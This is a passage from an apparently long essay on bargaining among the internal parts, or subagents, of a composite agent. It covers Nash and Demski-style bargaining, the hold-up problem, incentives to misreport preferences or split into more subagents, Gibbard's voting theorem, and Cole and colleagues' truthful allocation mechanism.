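A single bargain across all the types of world does more good and allows more gaming than separate bargains. But it leaves no time for games in the last three types, which is acceptable only if the gaming part there values the extra play in other worlds. Garrabrant expects that it doesn't, because the gaming part wants to play in its own world, whereas the world-saving part might care about every world she could have been in. He therefore gives the gaming part in each type of world its own seat in the bargain, with a fifth of the gaming weight. Every part then gets something,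 but the world-saving part does no more good than it would under separate bargains.

Demski also has the parties bargain once in *Geometric UDT* (2025), which applies updateless decision theory (UDT) to an AI that is unsure whether people value puppies or rainbows. The AI starts with even odds on the two hypotheses and will learn which is true within seconds. Filling a world with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the AI would have done in the world where the other is true counts just as much. Always making rainbows then has an expected value of 100, since it is worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they don't. Making whatever people turn out to value has an expected value of only 95, so the AI would make rainbows even after learning that people love puppies.

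Demski's remedy treats the hypotheses as parties to a Nash bargain. The disagreement point is what each would get from an AI that acted on the evidence, here 90 for the puppy hypothesis and 100 for the rainbow hypothesis. Neither can gain from there unless the other loses, so the AI makes whatever people turn out to value. Where the hypotheses can trade, both do better than at the disagreement point. One commenter thinks that making only rainbows was right, because rainbows take fewer resources to make and neither hypothesis values one world more than the other. Demski accepts this if even odds are the best description of what people want, but not if people have a definite preference that the AI doesn't know yet.

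Demski notes that his proposal, unlike Garrabrant's, is consistent with expected utility theory. The AI uses the product only once, to choose an efficient policy, and that policy also maximises some fixed weighted sum, as in Critch's proof. The married couple can also replace the product with a weighted sum. If they count each unit of Alice's utility about 3.7 times as much as a unit of Bob's, they maximise the sum by going to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't. They violate the independence axiom only if they bargain again whenever their prospects change.

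The proposal can fail to be efficient when two parties want exactly opposite things. Any change that helps one of them hurts the other, so at best both have a gain of zero. The product of the gains is then zero whatever happens to everyone else, so the rule ranks the disagreement point equally with an outcome that would greatly benefit a third party without hurting anyone. If every party has an exact opposite, any policy that is better for one party is worse for another, so every policy meets the efficiency requirement. Demski suggests that the policy might then need to be efficient only for some winning coalition of hypotheses, chosen to be very likely to include what people actually value.

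### Efficient investment

Some ways of strengthening a fallback position, such as learning to concentrate, also increase the total that the subagents have to divide. A rule that stops rewarding these improvements can therefore discourage useful effort as well as effort that only improves a subagent's bargaining position.

Economists study this as the *hold-up problem*, in which someone invests before bargaining and then has to share the returns with a party that paid none of the cost. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, analyse it for firms that cannot write a complete contract. A publisher might hire a printer for a set number of copies and later want an extra print run that the contract doesn't mention. Whoever owns the press can refuse. They will still agree to the run if it is worthwhile, because both know the facts and can renegotiate at no cost. But the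 owner gets a larger share of the proceeds, and both parties foresee this when they decide how much to invest in the relationship. In this model, the investments are distorted, but the outcome is efficient given those investments, whoever owns the press.

An investment that adds s to the pot and o to the investor's own fallback, without affecting the other party's, brings the investor

wᵢs + (1 − wᵢ)o

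under the standard rule. A fixed disagreement point removes the second term. David de Meza and Ben Lockwood, in *Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999), give an example that shows how much this can matter. A chef and a skipper can offer a luxury cruise that brings in 80. By researching charts, at a personal cost of 11, the skipper can raise that to 100. Without the chef, a skipper who owns the yacht can earn 50, or 60 with the charts, and one who doesn't can earn 20 elsewhere. The chef can earn 50 alone if she owns the yacht and 20 if she doesn't.

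The table shows how much the skipper gains from the research, before subtracting its cost. The last row adds a fixed disagreement point with equal weights.

| Rule | Skipper owns the yacht | Chef owns the yacht |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, equal weights | 15 | 10 |
| Outside option principle | 10 | 20 |
| Fixed disagreement point, equal weights | 10 | 10 |

The research is worth 20 to the pair and costs 11, so it should go ahead. Under the standard rule, the skipper does it only if he owns the yacht, because it then improves his fallback too. Under the outside option principle, he does it only if he doesn't own the yacht. When the chef owns it, she gets 50 whether or not he does the research, and he keeps the rest, including the full 20 that the charts add. When he owns it, he gets exactly what he could earn alone, which the charts raise by only 10, less than the research costs. With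 a fixed disagreement point, he never does the research.

Chiu (1998), in *Noncooperative Bargaining, Hostages, and Optimal Asset Ownership*, found the same reversal, in which losing an asset can strengthen the former owner's incentive to invest. De Meza and Lockwood (1998) explain in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?* that the original results hold if managers can pursue other work while they negotiate. If taking other work ends the negotiation, someone with an important investment to make should sometimes not own the assets he works with.

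A small change to the example undoes the reversal. In *Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited*, the skipper can also supervise changes to the yacht's keel, which raises his total cost to 16 and increases the yacht's own earning power by 10, regardless of who owns it. If the chef owns the yacht, his investment now raises her outside option from 50 to 60, and he gains only 10 by investing, compared with 20 if he owns it. Since investing costs him 16, under the outside option principle he now invests only if he owns the yacht.

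Rewarding fallbacks is also a poor way to encourage useful investment. When the chef owns the yacht, the standard rule would pay the skipper 4 for a course that raised his earnings elsewhere by 8 but did not improve the cruise, so he would take the course if it cost him 3.

Refunding useful preparation would work better. With a fixed disagreement point, repaying the skipper his 11 leaves 89 to divide instead of 80, so each side gains 4.5. But Grossman and Hart assume that no court could verify such effort. The parts of one person may see each other's efforts more clearly than a court could, though a part can still pass off strengthening its fallback position as self-improvement.

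Diffractor's ROSE value, which gives players nothing for being able to do harm that doesn't benefit them, makes the hold-up problem worse. A commenter gives the example of Bob, a baker who has made bread that he can hand to Alice or throw away. He would gain nothing by throwing it away, so the ROSE value treats withholding it as pointless harm, and Alice has to pay him only a cent. If the ingredients cost a dollar, Bob loses 99 cents by baking, and he won't bake again. Under the standard rule with equal weights, he would get half of what the bread is worth to Alice, so he would bake if it was worth more than two dollars to her. That still isn't efficient, because the bread is worth making whenever she values it at more than one dollar.

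The commenter proposes that Bob phone Alice before he bakes. He can still save a dollar then by not baking, so the ROSE value gives him $1.01 and the bread gets made. If Alice has only a 50% chance of wanting bread, she can promise $1.01 regardless, or $2.02 if she turns out to want it. If she might want it badly or only slightly, the payments still have to average $1.01, and each possible version of Alice would prefer that the others pay more. Once the bread is in the shop, she would also do better to break the agreement and offer a cent. A composite agent that used the ROSE value would therefore have to agree on terms before a subagent did any useful work, and refuse to reopen them afterwards.

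## Other ways to manipulate the rules

A rule that ignores fallback positions still depends on what the subagents want, how many there are and how much weight each has. A subagent that no longer gains by arming can try to distort these inputs instead. It can lie about its attitude to risk, hide an interest it shares with a rival, split into several subagents or contest the measure that sets the weights. It can also arm before the founding date, change its preferences, make conditional threats or win influence by prediction. Lying usually takes less effort than arming, but it can lead the composite agent to make a worse choice.

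### Pretending to be less averse to risk

Suppose two subagents with equal weights divide a pot of 1, and the designers have fixed both disagreement payoffs at zero. The first gets a utility of xᵃ from a share of x, and the second gets (1 − x)ᵇ from the rest. An exponent of 1 means that every part of the pot is worth the same. A smaller exponent means that each further part is worth less, so the subagent is *risk-averse*: it prefers a certain share to a gamble with the same average. The product rule maximises a log x + b log(1 − x). At the maximum, a/x equals b/(1 − x), so

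x = a/(a + b).

If a is 0.5 and b is 1, an honest first subagent gets a third of the pot. If it claims that a is 1, it gets half. On a twelve-hour Saturday, the lie is worth two hours. Fixing the disagreement point does nothing to prevent this, because the lie doesn't involve anyone's fallback. The exponent works just like a weight, so doubling the reported exponent gains a subagent as much as doubling its weight relative to its rival's. (Claiming that every hour is worth ten times as much gains nothing, since Nash's rule ignores the units of utility.)

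The same lie works under other rules. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved that the less risk-averse a party is, the less its opponent gets under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions (their theorems are restated in Rausser and Simon's 2016 paper *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*). In this example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first subagent about 38% if it is honest and 50% if it lies.

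Both subagents may also lie. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) considers two parties who divide a single good and may claim any degree of risk aversion. According to the summary in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003), each party does best to claim that it has no risk aversion, whatever the other claims, so they split the good evenly. They still divide the whole pot, but the second subagent gets half of it instead of the two thirds it would have got if both had been honest. A composite agent that expects such lies could skip the reports and split the pot evenly.

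Gómez finds a less definite result when the parties may also claim to enjoy risk. In his model, if their claims make the set of possible payoffs curve inward, a coin toss decides which of them gets everything. In an example equivalent to the one above, the first party's share can be anywhere from a quarter to a half. The coin toss sets these limits, because an even chance of the whole pot is worth as much to the first party as a certain quarter, and as much to the second as a certain half. A party that can commit to its claim first can choose the division it prefers within that range. If the second party does so, it can leave the first party with a quarter, less than the one-third share it would get if both were honest. Subagents may therefore put the effort they once spent on arms into committing first.

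With several goods, subagents can also lie about which goods they prefer. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that one equilibrium is roughly the division two parties would reach if they had equal budgets and bought the goods at market prices according to their true preferences. If the work part prefers morning hours and the play part prefers evening hours, each can still get its preferred half of the day. But Gómez notes that nobody had worked out the full set of equilibria for this case, so the subagents might settle on something worse.

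A subagent can sometimes gain by seeming more risk-averse than it is. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave a party worse off than no agreement. A more risk-averse party then needs better terms to accept the gamble. For example, a part of a person that wants security could gain by exaggerating its fear of a risky career change. The economist Martin Osborne finds a similar incentive in a different model, where each party tries to outlast the other without knowing how risk-averse the other is.

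Rausser and Simon's results suggest that a composite agent won't catch these lies by watching how its subagents handle ordinary risks. A party's toughness depends mainly on its willingness to risk a breakdown or some other very bad outcome. Rausser and Simon prove that a party can be more averse than another to every other kind of risk and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent.

### Hiding a shared interest

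Suppose a person divides her Saturday between writing and games. Her writing part cares only about writing, and a full day of it is worth 1. Her play part values a full day of games at 1 but also enjoys writing, which it values at 0.6 for a full day. If she spends a fraction p of the day writing, the product of their payoffs is

p × (0.6p + 1 − p) = p(1 − 0.4p).

This keeps rising until p reaches 1, so she writes all day. The writing part gets 1 and the play part gets 0.6.

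Now the play part falsely claims that it gets nothing from writing. The product becomes p(1 − p), and she spends half the day on each activity. The play part actually gets 0.5 from the games and 0.3 from the writing, for a total of 0.8, which is 0.2 more than before. The writing part's payoff falls from 1 to 0.5.

The play part could gain more by claiming to dislike writing. If it claimed that a full day of writing was worth −1, the product would be p(1 − 2p), and she would write for only a quarter of the day. The play part's true payoff would then be 0.9. The stronger the dislike it claims, the less she writes, so it is limited only by what the designers will believe. A weighted sum is no safer. With equal weights, honest reports favour writing by 1.6 to 1, but if the play part claims even a slight dislike of writing, she plays games all day.

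Both subagents can lose if both hide a shared interest. Suppose each values a day of its own hobby at 1, a day of the other's hobby at 0, and a day of cooking at 0.6. If both are honest, she cooks all day and each gets 0.6. If one claims to value cooking at only 0.45, she cooks for about 91% of the day and spends the rest on that subagent's hobby. The subagent that lied gets about 0.64 and the other gets about 0.55. But if both lie this way, she divides the day between the hobbies and doesn't cook, so each gets 0.5, less than if both had been honest.

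### Splitting into several subagents

If a rule gives every subagent equal weight, the play part can raise its share from half to two thirds by splitting into a love of games and a love of films.

The work part can split too, and neither has an obvious reason to stop. Suppose the pot is 100 and keeping each new or existing part distinct uses up one unit, perhaps because each needs time of its own. If one side has n parts and the other has m, the first side nets

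100n/(n + m) − n.

This is the same contest as arming when weights follow strength. Each side ends up with 25 parts and nets 25, but each would have netted 49 if both had kept to one part.

A composite agent can avoid this by fixing each side's total weight and making any new parts share it. But a side can still gain by splitting. In Garrabrant's example of a person who might be in any of five types of world, replacing her single gaming part with five that share its weight raises the total gaming from 2 to about 2.28 and cuts the good she does from 12 to 10.

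Splitting into five parts helps the gaming side because the rule multiplies together what each part gets. A single gaming part cares about its total across all types of world, so the rule can leave it with no games in the worlds where her work does the most good. With five parts, the product is zero if any of them gets nothing, so she has to play a little in every type of world.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on what the gaming part really wants. If it wants to play in its own world, as Garrabrant expects, the single part misrepresented its preferences, and dividing it corrects the mistake. If it cares only about the total, it gains 0.28 by pretending to be five parts, but both sides could do better still. If she played all the time in types 1 and 2, half the time in type 3 and never in types 4 and 5, she would get 2.5 of gaming and do 10.5 of good, instead of 2.28 and 10.

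She could use that trade as a test. Parts that really care about their own worlds would refuse it, because those in types 4 and 5 would get nothing. A gaming part that was only pretending would want to accept, but it might refuse if it expected her to treat it as a single part from then on and cut its gaming back to 2. She would therefore have to promise not to use its answer against it.

### Contesting the weights

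Designers who don't give every subagent equal weight need another way to set the weights. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) weights moral theories by credence. A designer could weight the parts of a person by how much of her time each part already occupies.

Suppose she sets the weights in this way once a month and divides a pot of 100 each week. Last month, her work part was in charge for 240 hours and her play part for 160, while neither was in charge for the other 80 waking hours. The weights are therefore 0.6 and 0.4, and the play part gets 40 a week. If it fills the 80 idle hours with scrolling through videos that it barely enjoys, both parts have 240 hours and the weights become equal. The play part then gets 50 in each of the next four weeks, a total gain of 40, so it will do this as long as the scrolling makes it worse off by less than 40. The work part can respond with busywork.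 As with arms, their efforts may cancel out without adding anything to the pot.

A part of a person that likes a moral theory's conclusions can try to raise her credence in the theory by influencing what she reads. Asking the subagents what weights they deserve would be worse than basing the weights on her credences. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) assumes that the designer sets the weights because there is no way to get the parties to report them truthfully.

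The safest measures are those that no subagent can affect, such as the weights in force on a past date. But such measures also miss real changes, such as a lasting new interest. Measuring at unannounced times would help a little, because a subagent would have to keep up the pretense all the time instead of for one month.

### What an honest voting rule has to give up

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard 1977) proves that very few voting rules are *strategy-proof*, meaning that no voter, whatever their preferences, can ever raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking. In the paper's model, each voter ranks the options without ties, and the rankings determine each option's probability of being chosen.

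Gibbard shows that every strategy-proof scheme amounts to a lottery over schemes that either depend on a single voter's ballot or can only choose between two options fixed in advance. If there are at least three options and the scheme never chooses one that everyone ranks below another, the two-option schemes are ruled out, because everyone might prefer a third option. This leaves only *random dictatorship*, the same lottery over favourites that can serve as a disagreement point.

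Using this lottery to make the final decision can be very wasteful. Suppose it decided the whole day for the world-saver and gamer who could design educational games. The two parts would expect eight and four hours. The compromise of designing educational games would be worth 9.6 hours to each, but the lottery would never select it because neither part ranks it first.

Gibbard uses a compromise of this kind to prove a stronger result. If a strategy-proof scheme never chooses a lottery when everyone would prefer another, then one voter is always the dictator. The composite agent can therefore reach the efficient bargain over educational games only by accepting that some subagent may sometimes gain by lying, or by giving all the power to one subagent.

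Other changes to the voting rule don't help much. Aanund Hylland later showed that random dictatorship remains the result even if voters can report how strongly they feel. *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barbera, 1977) proves that every scheme that relies less on chance and respects unanimous wishes either has a dictator or can be manipulated. If voters can rank options as tied, random dictatorship has to be extended to say what happens when the chosen voter has several favourites. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness.

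These results assume that voters might rank the options in any order. A composite agent that faces only two options can prevent strategic voting by taking a weighted vote, since a subagent could only hurt itself by voting against its favourite. When a subagent cares only about what it receives itself, there is another way to give it a reason to be honest.

### Paying for honesty with part of the pot

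Cole and colleagues study divisible goods that go to separate owners, with no payments between the owners. They start from proportional fairness, which is the geometric rule with receiving nothing as its zero point. A party can manipulate this rule even when there are only two parties and two goods. Their *partial allocation mechanism* removes the incentive by withholding part of what each party would have received. With equal weights, the mechanism works as follows.

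1. Compute the proportionally fair division from everyone's reports.
2. For each party, compute the division that the others would have reached without it.
3. Divide the product of the others' values in the first division by the product of their values in the second. The party keeps this fraction of its own bundle, and the mechanism discards the rest.

A party therefore pays for the inconvenience it causes the others. To see why lying can't help, multiply the party's value for its bundle by the fraction it keeps. The result is

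(its own value × the others' values with it present) / (the others' values without it).

The party's report does not affect the denominator. The numerator is the product that the proportionally fair rule maximises when the party reports honestly. If the party lies, the rule maximises something else, so the party gets the same amount or less.

The mechanism can waste much of what the subagents are dividing. Suppose two subagents with equal weights both want a single pot of 100. The fair division gives each of them 50. Each one's presence reduces the other's share from 100 to 50, so the mechanism lets each keep only half of its 50. Each ends up with 25, and the mechanism discards the remaining 50. In the arming example, each subagent netted 30 under the standard rule, so this mechanism would leave both worse off than the arms race did.

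The mechanism works better when the subagents want different things. In the example of morning and evening hours, each part values its preferred hours at 2 and the others at 1, so the fair division is worth 12 to each. Without the other, each part would have the whole day, worth 18, so the mechanism lets each keep 12/18, or two thirds, of its bundle, worth 8. Giving each part half of the morning and half of the evening would be worth 9, and neither part could gain by lying under that division either. The mechanism beats this simple division only if each part values its preferred hours at more than about 2.4 times the others. If the ratio is 5, each part gets 25 from the mechanism and 18 from the simple division.

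Cole and colleagues prove that their mechanism gives every party at least 1/e, or about 37%, of its proportionally fair value, regardless of the number of parties or their weights. They also prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee each of two parties more than three quarters of that value, and that this limit falls towards a half as the number of parties grows. They offer a second mechanism that wastes less when many parties compete for each good, but a composite agent with only a few subagents would rarely meet that condition.

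The partial allocation mechanism doesn't prevent the other kinds of manipulation either. It doesn't cover shared interests, because it assumes that no party cares what the others receive. A subagent can also still gain by splitting in two if every subagent has equal weight. When two subagents share a pot of 100 units, each ends up with 25. If one of them splits, each of the resulting three gets a third of the pot and keeps four ninths of that third, or about 15 units, so the two halves together have about 30.

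Finally, the composite agent must actually leave the discarded hours unused. Once the reports are in, every subagent would prefer to divide those hours. If the subagents expect this, they will choose their reports with the extra hours in mind, and honest reporting may no longer be their best strategy.

### Whether subagents can keep secrets from each other

Lies about preferences only work if the other subagents can't detect them. Firms and political parties can hide what they want, but this isn't possible for the moral theories in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's work, because the same person holds all of them. She can work out for herself how a utilitarian theory ranks her options, so she doesn't have to rely on a report that could be false, though she may still misjudge what the theory implies.

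The parts of a person are probably somewhere in between. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2013) models a brain in which several systems compete for limited resources, and each system has better information than the coordinator about how much it needs. The best mechanism in the model caps what each system can have, and lowers that cap when other systems request more. A system that has reached its cap gains little by exaggerating its needs.

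*The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*, by Brocas and Carrillo, also assumes that brain systems have different information and time horizons. The best response is a rule of the form "work more today if you want to consume more today". A part that wants to play games has less reason to overstate how much it wants them if it has to accept an extra hour of work for each extra hour of play. Both models draw on neuroscience for their assumptions, but they derive the consequences of private information, so they aren't evidence of how much the parts of a person can hide.

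Parts of a person also share a history, which can expose some lies, but a useful lie may be consistent with nearly everything a part has done. The play part that hides its interest in writing prefers games to writing, so it would choose games whenever it had a day to itself. Its interest would show only if the console broke and it wrote instead of doing nothing. To keep the secret, it would have to give up writing on those days too.

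A part may also come to believe its own claims. A play part that sincerely thinks it dislikes writing will seem honest however closely the others question it. A better check would be to have her write on a few Saturdays and see whether the play part enjoys it.
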